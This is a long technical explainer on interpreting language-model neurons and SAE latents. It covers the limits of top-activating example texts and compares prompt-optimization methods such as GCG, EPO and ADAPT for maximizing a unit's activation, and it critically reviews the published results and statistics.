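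A larger corpus does not change these numbers, because $q$ and the length of the list stay the same. It does contain more texts with $A$ but without $B$. If $A$ occurs a million times and $q = 0.99$, there are 10,000 such texts, and their activations would show whether $B$ matters. Most of them are not on the list, so someone has to search for them, which requires already suspecting $B$. A person can also write the missing texts, for example by putting Corvallis in a sentence about a railway station, with no mention of a university or a state.

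An SAE latent may itself combine two features. Shi and colleagues review evidence that an SAE with too few latents reduces its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent. An explanation that mentions both features would then be correct, but the top-activating texts wouldn't show whether the SAE merged the features or the language model already represents them as one.

### What the top of the range leaves out

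Top-activating texts show a unit at its most active, which may be unlike its ordinary behaviour, as with the "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same problem for SAE latents, and compares naming a latent after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". It suggests that websites for browsing latents should show what fraction of all activations each group of examples represents.

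*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether people could pick out the one text that did not activate an SAE latent among several that did. Across 56 latents, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating texts came from the highest tenths of the activation range. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lower tenths. So the top texts make a typical latent look more consistent than it is, but the problem is small for the most interpretable ones.

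Top-activating texts leave out weak activations, which can be so numerous that they add up to more than the strong ones. One defence of using the top texts is that a single activation of 7.1 has a larger immediate effect than one of 1.9, because an MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed output vector to the residual stream. But for the invented kettle neuron, "he signed the lease" accounts for 88% of the summed activation in the corpus, and 75% even if the activations are squared to give strong ones more weight. An explanation can leave out the leases if readers only want to know when the neuron has an unusually strong effect, but not if they want to predict what it usually does.

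The list also omits texts on which the unit is unexpectedly inactive. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Chanin and colleagues' work on Gemma 2 2B. One SAE latent activates on words that begin with S, and someone who reads its top texts would probably explain it that way. But it stays at zero on "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. Turning off this second latent considerably reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The second latent therefore carried the information about the letter S in place of the first one.

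The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages this. Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, for "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". Other S-words then produce the activation vector $w_1$, and "short" produces $w_1 + w_2$. An SAE with one latent per direction needs both latents active for "short", each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. If the second latent's output is instead $w_1 + w_2$, the first latent can be inactive on "short". The reconstruction is just as good, but only one latent is active, which halves the penalty. Even if every output vector must have length 1, the second latent needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is still smaller than with two active latents.

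In tests on first letters, the average rate of such omissions reached about 35% in some SAEs, though this figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. A longer list of top-activating texts would not reveal the omission, because "short" would never be on it. To find it, someone has to use the explanation to predict where the latent should be active and then check.

### Several explanations for one neuron

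If a neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input, a single explanation will either leave some out or become too vague to be useful. NeuronScope, a procedure from Liu and colleagues, addresses this problem by splitting draft explanations and refining each part. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also describes a unit with several concepts instead of one.

Liu and colleagues have a language model use each explanation to predict activations on held-out texts, then score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The table averages their results over the four layers they examined in each model.

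| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Refinement improved the average score in all twelve layers, by between 0.05 and 0.10. This is not surprising, because the procedure can try up to 40 candidates and keeps the best. Both columns come from NeuronScope and use the same split into several explanations, so they show that rewriting an explanation in response to its score helps, but not that several explanations predict a neuron better than one good explanation does. For Transluce's single explanations, Liu and colleagues only compare the wording side by side for a few neurons.

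The number of explanations is also an uncertain measure of how many kinds of input a neuron responds to. The procedure groups written explanations rather than texts, so the count goes up if the language model describes one pattern in two sufficiently different ways. For example, the neuron whose first draft explanation was about calculation has six final explanations. One is about incomplete code and another is about faulty code, which may well be the same pattern. The benefit of the approach is clearer for the neuron with the city names. According to one of its new explanations, the token "Rolla" activates it most strongly, which is specific enough to check.

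NeuronScope still begins with a neuron's highest activations, so it can separate several kinds of input that appear among the top texts, but it cannot find one that appears only in texts that activate the neuron less strongly. For the kettle neuron, it might separate the overflowing kettles from the instructions to boil water, but the leases would never reach the model that writes the first draft.

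## How can a prompt be optimized to activate a neuron?

Prompt optimization starts from an arbitrary text and changes its tokens to maximize the neuron's activation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt allows about 600,000 single-token changes, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. A practical method therefore needs a way to guess, with little computation, which changes are worth testing.

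### Pixels and tokens

For images, the gradient estimates which changes will raise a neuron's activation. The activation varies smoothly with the value of each pixel, and one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives its rate of change with respect to every pixel value. The optimizer moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This procedure, called gradient ascent, works because the steps are small enough for the gradient to predict their effect, and because every intermediate result is still an image.

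Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can fade gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". However, a model converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, before the first layer, and the neuron's activation varies smoothly with these vectors. An optimizer can therefore apply gradient ascent to the embeddings. But the vocabulary supplies only tens of thousands of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a step away from one token almost never ends on another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses the term "soft token" for a vector in this space that need not correspond to any word. Gradient ascent produces a sequence of these soft tokens, which people can't read.

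Replacing each soft token with the nearest real one doesn't solve the problem, because the nearest real token is usually far away. In the small language model that *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* studied in 2018, the average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the closest real word was only 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The activation can also drop sharply. For coordinates of BERT's layer outputs, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) reached an average activation of 42.5 with free vectors but only 1.28 with the best single word.

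### Blending words

The 2018 paper also describes an attempt to keep the optimizer closer to real words by requiring the vector at each position to be a weighted average of word embeddings, with positive weights that sum to one. The optimizer adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, and at the end the word with the largest weight is chosen for each position.

Rounding a blend of embeddings to a single word can lose most of the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the last token's embedding, one for heat and one for containers. "Oven" has the values 7 and 0.2, and "jug" has 0.2 and 7, so each word gives an activation of 1.4. An equal blend of the two has the values 3.6 and 3.6 and gives 13.0. Rounding the blend to either word brings the activation back down to 1.4. "Kettle", with the values 3 and 2, would give 6, but it has no weight in the best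 blend, so rounding can't select it.

The researchers therefore used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which pushes the weights towards a single word while the optimization is still running. If $p$ is the vector of weights at one position, the model receives a blend with the weights

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $g$ is random noise and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The noise has a particular distribution, chosen so that taking the word with the largest weight amounts to drawing a word at random according to $p$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at $\tau = 1$, but 99.995% and 0.005% at $\tau = 0.1$. The optimizer starts with a high temperature, at which it can explore blends, and lowers it slowly until almost all the weight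 is on one word.

This worked in the 2018 model, a pair of small recurrent networks trained on 566,435 image captions. One network predicted the next word and the other predicted features of the picture. Five-word inputs were optimized to activate coordinates of the output layers and groups of hidden neurons. With Gumbel noise and a falling temperature, the optimized inputs activated these units more strongly than the best texts from a corpus search. None of the relaxations was competitive after rounding without the noise and falling temperature. For the unit that predicts the word "umbrella", the optimizer produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an".

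The same trick was unreliable on BERT, a much larger model. To help the optimizer, Bäuerle and Wexler started it from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. Other runs never got back to the starting sentence's activation. Runs succeeded more often when the optimizer could change only one word, but some of these failed too.

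In one failed run, the best word for the position was "hands", but it had received a very low weight, and as the temperature fell, the optimizer could no longer bring it back. It ended up choosing among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, "for" produced a high activation but the words nearest to it in embedding space did not. The gradient at a neighbouring point would therefore give little indication that "for" was worth trying.

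The code seems to have worked correctly. When the researchers changed the objective to matching all of a layer's activations, the same procedure recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. A whole layer gives the optimizer far more information about the sentence than a single neuron does.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Later methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to decide which token swaps to try. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) traces this idea to HotFlip (2018), which substituted tokens in the input of character-level text classifiers, and to AutoPrompt (2020), which extended it to models such as BERT.

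The calculation relies on a different way of writing the embedding lookup. A one-hot vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the table of embeddings returns the chosen token's embedding, exactly as a lookup would. But a multiplication has a gradient with respect to its inputs, so a backward pass can give a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. If $x_p$ is the embedding at position $p$, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of tokens $a$ and $b$, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $b$ is

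$$\hat{\Delta} = (E_b - E_a) \cdot \nabla_{x_p} f .$$

One forward and one backward pass thus give estimates for all 600,000 swaps. These estimates account for attention and every layer below the neuron, because the backward pass runs through all of them. However, the formula assumes that the activation keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from one embedding to the other. This is reasonable for a small change to a pixel but not for a jump between words.

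The invented heat-and-container neuron shows what can go wrong. Suppose the prompt ends in "pot", with a heat value of 2 and a container value of 1, so the activation, which is their product, is 2. The activation's rate of change with heat is the container value, 1, and its rate of change with the container value is the heat value, 2. Replacing "pot" with "jug" changes the heat value by −1.8 and the container value by 6, so the estimated gain is $1 \times (-1.8) + 2 \times 6 = 10.2$.

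| New last word | Heat | Container | Activation | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jug | 0.2 | 7 | 1.4 | +10.2 | −0.6 |
| oven | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| kettle | 3 | 2 | 6.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |

The gradient ranks "kettle" last, but "kettle" is the only one of the three words that raises the activation. A search that used only these estimates would choose "jug" and lower the activation. If the search instead shortlists all three words and runs the model on each, it will choose "kettle".

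Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. It starts with a random prompt and uses the gradient to shortlist perhaps a few hundred tokens for each position. It then makes a batch of candidates, each of which replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. The model runs on every candidate, the one with the best measured score becomes the new prompt, and the search repeats. If the gradient overrates a swap, the search wastes a candidate but doesn't mistake the swap for an improvement, because it measures the actual score. But it never tests a good swap that the gradient ranks too low for the shortlist.

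In practice, the estimates are also noisy. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, Cardoso and colleagues found that the highest-ranked swaps on the shortlist were hardly more likely than the others to raise the activation, though they produced a disproportionate share of the total gain.

When an SAE latent stays at zero for any small change in the input, its gradient is also zero, so the estimated effect of every swap is zero. A search can avoid this by maximizing the value that the encoder computes before it sets low values to zero.

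### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG optimizes only the activation. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to maximize the penalized objective from the first section, $L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$, where $H$ is the average cross-entropy per token. The best $\lambda$ depends on the neuron and on how much fluency the reader wants, so they could not reliably choose it in advance. EPO therefore uses several values at once and keeps one prompt for each. The experiments on Pythia-12B used eight values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.

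The search begins with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. Each round then has four steps:

1. For each prompt, a backward pass gives the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty. The search shortlists the 512 tokens with the best estimates at each position.
2. Each prompt produces 32 children. A child is a copy of the prompt in which a random token from the shortlist replaces the token at one random position.
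3. The model runs on all 256 children to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
4. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, the child with the highest $L_\lambda$ survives to the next round.

The children compete in one pool, so a prompt can have descendants at a different value of $\lambda$, and one child can take several of the eight places. Requiring the eight survivors to differ from one another worked substantially worse. GCG is the special case with a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

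A shortlist of 512 tokens for each of 12 positions allows 6,144 swaps, and a prompt's 32 children test about 0.5% of them. A shorter shortlist makes the search settle faster but, in the researchers' rough experience, produces much less fluent prompts. They suggest lengthening the shortlist as the search goes on, though they did not compare settings systematically.

Even so, the search often gets stuck on a prompt that no single swap improves. So every 30 rounds, EPO draws a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6, keeps only the prompt that scores best at that value, and restarts from it. The prompts are worse at first, but within ten rounds they are typically better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

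Even with restarts, the result depends on the starting prompt. The researchers ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, with different random prompts, and the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who ran the search only once could conclude that the neuron's activation never gets much above 2.4.

A run lasts 300 rounds and evaluates $8 \times 32 \times 300 = 76{,}800$ candidate prompts. These prompts contain fewer than a million tokens in total, compared with the 500 million in the researchers' corpus search. But a corpus search covers every neuron in one pass, while EPO needs a separate run for each. A run took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 processor. At that speed, one run for each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 2.9 years. The corpus search by Choi and colleagues covers them all in 64 hours on two A100s.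 This comparison is approximate because the models and processors differ, but EPO is clearly better suited to studying a few units than to cataloguing a model.

### One neuron at three fluency weights

EPO returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt in the run beats on both activation and fluency. The published frontier for one neuron contains 12 prompts. EPO keeps only eight prompts after each round, so this frontier must include prompts from earlier rounds.

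The frontier for MLP neuron 0 in layer 2 has eight prompts. The table shows four of them, with their scores at three values of $\lambda$.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Score, $\lambda = 10$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 42 | 3.75 | −37.5 | −3.80 | −0.42 |
| HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 | −41.4 | −1.81 | 2.15 |
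| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 | −58.4 | −1.60 | 4.08 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 | −112.9 | −5.25 | 5.51 |

Among the three prompts that activate the neuron, $\lambda = 10$ selects the one with an activation of 2.59, $\lambda = 1$ selects 4.71, and $\lambda = 0.1$ selects 6.71. Going from 4.71 to 6.71 adds 2.00 to the activation and 5.65 to the cross-entropy. The penalty for the extra cross-entropy is 5.65 at $\lambda = 1$, which is more than the gain in activation, but only 0.57 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

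When the first prompt is also available, $\lambda = 10$ selects it, even though it doesn't activate the neuron. Its cross-entropy is lower by 0.66, which raises its score by 6.6 points, more than the 2.64 it loses from the missing activation. Among all the prompts on the frontier, the inactive one has the best score at every $\lambda$ above about 4.1. If these eight prompts were the candidates at a restart, the search would keep the inactive one about a third of the time.

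The other four prompts on the frontier don't change the result at $\lambda = 1$ or $\lambda = 0.1$. One of them, with an activation of 3.93 and a cross-entropy of 5.57, is the strongest that meets the researchers' criterion for in-distribution text, a cross-entropy below 6. It is therefore more informative about how the neuron behaves on ordinary text than the prompt that reaches 6.71.

These weights do not necessarily suit other units. If a unit's activations are ten times as large, $\lambda$ has to be ten times as large for the same trade-off. Thompson and colleagues chose their range for activations of about the same size as the cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling. This matters especially for SAE latents, whose highest activations tend to be much larger in later layers.

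The fluency score can come from a different model if it divides text into the same tokens. The researchers found that a larger scoring model made the prompts easier to understand, but for simplicity they studied Pythia-12B and also used it to score fluency.

Neighbouring prompts on a frontier are also useful to compare because they often share most of their tokens. For neuron 5 in layer 27, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." has an activation of −0.11. Replacing the final full stop with a separate "m" raises the activation to 2.27, while the perplexity rises only from 25 to 29. This pair shows that the ending affects the activation, but not how much the earlier words contribute.

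### Changing several tokens at once

EPO changes one token at a time, so it can miss improvements that require two changes together. For example, a useful word may consist of two tokens. Adding only one of them leaves a meaningless fragment, which lowers the fluency and may not increase the activation, so the search rejects that step and never reaches the complete word. EPO also keeps the length of each prompt fixed. A later version by Thompson and Sklar, which Cardoso and colleagues describe, can also insert and delete tokens.

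*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) introduces two ways to make larger changes to prompts. One, EPO-Assist, sends the current prompts to GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model, every 50 rounds. GPT-4o writes new variations, which join the population and go through the usual gradient-guided swaps and selection. It isn't given an explanation of the SAE latent or any top-activating texts, so it has to infer the pattern from EPO's prompts. If it guesses wrongly, the new prompts should activate the latent weakly and drop out. But if a latent has several triggers, GPT-4o may only write better sentences about the one EPO has already found.

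EPO-Inpainting rewrites part of the prompt every 15 rounds. It keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, and each remaining token has a 25% chance of staying. On average, this leaves $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 56\%$ of the prompt to replace. A model called LLaDA fills the gaps. It was trained to restore missing tokens using the text on both sides, rather than to write from left to right, so it can fit new words between the ones that stay.

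This procedure assumes that the tokens where the latent is active are the ones to keep. But if the latent is active on a surname because of a first name five tokens earlier, inpainting may keep the surname and overwrite the first name. The first name may still be among the tokens kept by chance, and the selection step can discard a rewrite that lost the activation. Even so, the method probably suits latents that respond to particular words better than those that respond to the surrounding context.

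Graham and colleagues compared the methods on 102 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, using only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than EPO on 60% of the latents and a lower one on 37%. For EPO-Assist, the figures were 57% and 38%. With so few latents, the 95% interval for the 57% runs from 47% to 66%, so its advantage over EPO is uncertain. Calling the additional models adds little time, because the gradient calculations still take up most of it.

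### A better start and separate groups

Cardoso and colleagues noticed that GCG's success depended heavily on the initial prompt. ADAPT, their method for SAE latents, therefore builds its initial prompts with a beam search, which keeps several partial prompts, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and retains the extensions with the highest activations. They start from 5,000 single tokens, keep 30 partial prompts, and try 32 extensions of each. This stage needs no gradients, since the forward pass that measures a prompt's activation also gives the probabilities for its next token.

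ADAPT's beam search inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt as well as adding them at the end. This helps because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token. If a latent responds only to one word, a search that only added tokens at the end would have to end each extension in that word to keep the activation high, so it would keep repeating the word. Inserting tokens in the middle lets the search leave the word at the end and improve the text before it.

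The main search then runs for 25 rounds on ten prompts. In each round, ADAPT is equally likely to use gradient-guided swaps or to draw replacements from the model's own predictions for that position. The predicted tokens fit the preceding text but aren't chosen to activate the latent. Gradient-guided swaps are, though they often make no sense in context. Using both methods means that one can propose a good swap the other misses.

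ADAPT also applies the fluency penalty gradually, and only above a threshold. The score of a prompt in round $i$ is

$$f(t) - \lambda_i \max(0, H(t) - c), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(i - m)}},$$

where $c$ is the threshold, $m$ is the round in which the weight increases fastest, and $s$ sets how sudden the increase is. In the published settings, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3. If the threshold were 6, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 5 would have no penalty, while one with a cross-entropy of 8 would lose up to 6 points. The search can thus look for strong activations early on and make the prompts more fluent later. This seems sensible given that a constant penalty made GCG's activations lower in the same study.

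The other main change is that ADAPT divides its prompts into three groups, each with its own beam search. EPO selects all its prompts from one pool, and after a restart they all descend from a single survivor. The frontier for the layer-2 neuron is typical of EPO's results. Six of its eight prompts contain the phrase "and other discoursing", so they show one way to activate the neuron at several levels of fluency. In ADAPT, each group keeps two places for its own best prompts, however well the other groups do. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, with a limit on how many one group can take.

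ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the 486 latents tested. The separate groups may be as useful for explaining a latent as the higher activations, because they can supply several examples that do not descend from the same prompt. However, the score does not reward the groups for being different. If all three end with the same kind of text, the latent may have only one trigger, or the search may reach that trigger more easily than its other triggers.

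## What can optimized prompts get wrong?

An optimized prompt can mislead people in two ways. The search may stop at a prompt that activates the neuron far less than others would, so the prompt's wording may have little to do with the neuron's main triggers. Or the search may find a prompt that activates the neuron strongly but is so unlike ordinary text that it reveals little about how the neuron behaves when people use the model.

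### Searches that stop too early

Comparing activations can sometimes prove that a search has failed, without interpreting the texts. If an SAE latent's highest activation on the corpus is 10 and the optimizer returns a prompt with an activation of 6, the optimizer has missed a better prompt, the corpus passage that reached 10.

Comparing an optimized prompt with a top-activating passage is fair only if they have the same length. Cardoso and colleagues optimized prompts of ten tokens, but a corpus passage may be ten times as long, and some latents activate strongly only after a lot of preceding text. A simple check is to cut the top passage down to the ten tokens that end at its highest activation. If the shortened passage still activates the latent more than the prompt does, the search failed to find the best ten-token prompt.

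Both activations also have to come from the same measurement. Graham and colleagues divide every activation by the latent's corpus maximum, so the top-activating texts should never score above 1, but one scores 35 in their results. The divisor can't be the true maximum for that latent, so a ratio of 3 for an optimized prompt would prove nothing. Even when the measurements agree, a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the optimization succeeded, because other prompts may activate the latent much more strongly.

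The result of an optimization run depends heavily on luck. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, and the highest activation each run found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 overall, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. So at least one run found no reasonably fluent prompt that activated the neuron, even though the neuron responds to a very common English phrase.

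Cardoso and colleagues compared four search methods on 486 SAE latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The methods were GCG, EPO, their own ADAPT, and BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients and only adds likely next tokens to the end of the prompt. The table gives, for each pair of methods, the percentage of latents on which the first reached a higher activation than the second.

| First method | Second method | Latents on which the first did better |
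|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

These figures also put a lower limit on how often each method fails to find the best prompt, because whenever one method beats another at the same prompt length, the loser has missed a better prompt. GCG therefore missed the best prompt on at least 70% of the latents, and ADAPT on at least 30%. Many of ADAPT's losses were probably small, since GCG seldom matched the five highest-activating corpus texts on a latent where ADAPT did not.

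GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two often failed on different latents. This may be why ADAPT, which uses both a beam search and gradients, performed more evenly across layers. EPO's poor results are partly due to how it was tested. Some of its prompts are fluent variations with lower activations, and all of them come from one pool, while GCG's score was the best of six independent searches. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds in this test, compared with 300 in the original experiments.

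Some of the failures come from the gradient estimates that GCG uses to shortlist token swaps. Cardoso and colleagues tested these estimates on 50 latents, using replacement tokens from the gradient's shortlist and from the language model's own predictions for the position being replaced. Within the shortlist, a better rank hardly made a swap more likely to help. Among the predicted tokens, many of the helpful swaps had some of the worst gradient ranks in the vocabulary, so GCG would never have tried them. The tokens with those ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting. If a unit responds to a comma after a place name, a search guided only by gradients could easily miss the comma.

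The gradient still carries some information. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient ranks helped more often. The gradient seems more useful for making a shortlist of tokens than for choosing from that shortlist.

Chance also affects the search after it has started, because GCG picks positions and replacements at random. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 latents from the last three layers, most of them difficult, running GCG three times from one fluent prompt and three times from one string of random tokens. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same start was 20% of the corpus maximum. The gap would grow with more runs. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap among ten runs is about 1.8 times as large as among three.

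The fluent start did better than the random one in 62% of comparisons. If there was one comparison per latent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. The researchers had also picked these two starting prompts because they did best and worst among six in earlier runs. The result shows that the starting point can matter, but it is weak evidence that fluent starts are better in general.

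### Optima that no text can reach

A search can also find inputs that activate a unit strongly but don't match any real word. Baeumel and colleagues searched for the inputs that most strongly activate a sample of 924 units in BERT, 77 from each of its 12 layers. Each unit was one coordinate of a layer's output, not an MLP neuron. They placed a single free vector between BERT's start and end tokens and optimized it for 5,000 steps of gradient ascent, with no penalty for moving away from real words. For comparison, they also tried each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary.

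The optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with only 1.28 for the best single words. Length does not explain this gap, since the optimized vectors were only 1.29 times as long.

The optimized vectors were also not close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest one was 0.12. In the same space, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", and about half the vocabulary has a similarity to "sofa" of between 0.1 and 0.2. If 30,522 words pointed evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, a random vector would be about as close to its nearest word, with a similarity of about 0.15.

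Describing a unit by the word nearest to its optimized vector therefore gives nonsense. For unit 225 in the first layer, the three nearest words are "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word was not the one that activated the unit most.

Baeumel and colleagues call these vectors "maximally faithful interpretations" of the units. In their view, words produce only about 3% of the activation a unit could reach, so an explanation in terms of words misses most of what the unit encodes.

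The same numbers support the opposite reading. In normal use, BERT's input always consists of embeddings from its vocabulary, so no text puts anything like the optimized vector into the first layer. The activation of 42.5 does not occur in use, and it did not occur in training. On this reading, the 3% is what matters, and the rest is a by-product of how the function extends outside the region where training shaped it.

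If the aim is to predict what a neuron does on text, the opposite reading is more convincing, because these vectors don't correspond to any text. Even among all possible vectors, a single maximum would not explain the neuron, because it doesn't predict the activation for any other vector. Single neurons may well not encode words, but showing this would require finding that word-based explanations mispredict activations on real text.

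The 3% figure is also too low as an estimate of what text can do. Baeumel and colleagues tested single words without context, and a word may activate a unit much more strongly in the right sentence. They mention longer inputs as future work.

They also concede that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network in an uninterpretable part of the space. Their experiment with groups of units fits this explanation. For each of 100 words, they selected the units that the word activated most relative to each unit's best word, then optimized a vector for the group's average activation. The original word was never the nearest word to the vector for groups of 10, but it was the nearest in 67% of cases for groups of 250. The difference between how strongly the vector and the word activated the group also shrank, and for groups of 450, the vector's activation was only 1.7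 times the word's.

This makes sense, because a single activation barely constrains a vector with 768 coordinates, so gradient ascent can match it with a vector far from any in the vocabulary. Several hundred activations constrain the vector much more. Since the researchers used the word to choose the group, the result does not show that BERT stores a word in 250 units. But it does show that the method can return something recognizable, and that the vectors for single units are strange partly because the target contains so little information.

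GCG and EPO use real tokens, so they can't produce input vectors that match no token, but their prompts can still be far from anything people write. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* provides some indirect evidence of this. The evidence is indirect because GCG optimized the prompts to produce the same continuations as a natural prompt, rather than to activate a unit. A simple classifier could tell these prompts from natural ones with high accuracy using only a few coordinates of the activations at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance when telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so a lack of grammar is probably not what distinguished the optimized prompts.

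The same study then set the distinguishing coordinates to zero, which was expected to disrupt the optimized prompts more. But in most layers, this change affected the model's predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt. A prompt can therefore look unusual inside the model and still depend on much the same coordinates as ordinary text.

### The dispute over fluency

Researchers usually keep a search close to ordinary text by adding a fluency penalty, but they disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Thompson and colleagues argue that fluent text is a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, so a search with nothing to keep it there will produce gibberish. Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to occur when people use the model and to reveal patterns that hold for other inputs. These arguments are reasonable, but neither group tested whether fluent prompts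 lead to more faithful explanations.

Graham and colleagues checked whether cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency by having five annotators rate 80 sentences. The ranking by average rating had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by cross-entropy. However, the sentences came from a story-rewriting task, and some were by GPT-4o, which writes much more fluently than a gradient search, so large differences between the methods could account for much of the correlation. A text that repeats one word can also have very low cross-entropy without being fluent, so the researchers excluded prompts with a cross-entropy below 3 as well as those above 9.

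Cardoso and colleagues are more sceptical. People who attack chatbots want fluent prompts partly because filters block gibberish, but there is no such filter when the target is a unit's activation. They separately tested the two remaining possible benefits of the fluency penalty, which are keeping the search from getting stuck and making the prompts easier to interpret.

One experiment ran GCG on the 50 difficult latents with a constant penalty, using weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations, so the penalty hindered the search. This may not hold for ADAPT, which applies most of its penalty late in the search.

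Three raters, including an author of the study, judged the interpretability of prompts for 60 latents. These were the 50 difficult ones and ten more on which the search had beaten the corpus maximum. For each latent, the raters saw three prompts in random order, one each from plain GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that closely matches the top-activating texts). The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's.

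The penalty may have shown no effect because it was too small. The difficult latents come from late layers, where activations tend to be high. If a latent's activation reaches 100 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the search would give up at most 5% of the activation to lower the cross-entropy from 12 to 7, a large improvement in fluency. The raters also never saw ADAPT without its penalty, so its higher ratings could come from the penalty, the better search or both.

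The statistical significance of ADAPT's advantage is probably overstated too. The reported $p$-value is below $10^{-8}$, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a statistic of 4,459.5. With 60 pairs, the largest possible statistic is $60 \times 61 / 2 = 1{,}830$, so the analysis must have treated several ratings of the same latent as separate observations. Agreement among the raters was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

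A more basic problem is that the ratings can't show which method is more faithful. The raters saw the top-activating texts and an explanation by Cardoso and colleagues, and they gave the highest mark to prompts that matched those texts. Suppose a latent responds to legal disputes in any language, but nearly all the texts about disputes in the corpus are in English. A Portuguese prompt would show that the language doesn't matter, an advantage Cardoso and colleagues claim for optimization. On their scale, it would get a 4, while an English prompt that added nothing to the corpus search would get a 5. If the top-activating texts were misleading, a prompt that corrected them might get a 1.

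The ratings therefore measure how well each search reproduces the result of a corpus search. They are still useful evidence that meaningless strings can't easily activate these latents more than any corpus text does. If they could, the raters should have seen more of them. Instead, for plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and nearly all the prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were interpretable. A stronger search might still find meaningless strings that beat the corpus maximum, as these runs lasted only 50 rounds.

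Neither test addresses Thompson and Graham's main reason for wanting fluency, which is that fluent prompts resemble the inputs a model actually receives. The fluency penalty lowers the neuron's activation, which is acceptable to someone who wants to predict its behaviour on such inputs, but a defect for someone who wants to know the most extreme response it can give.

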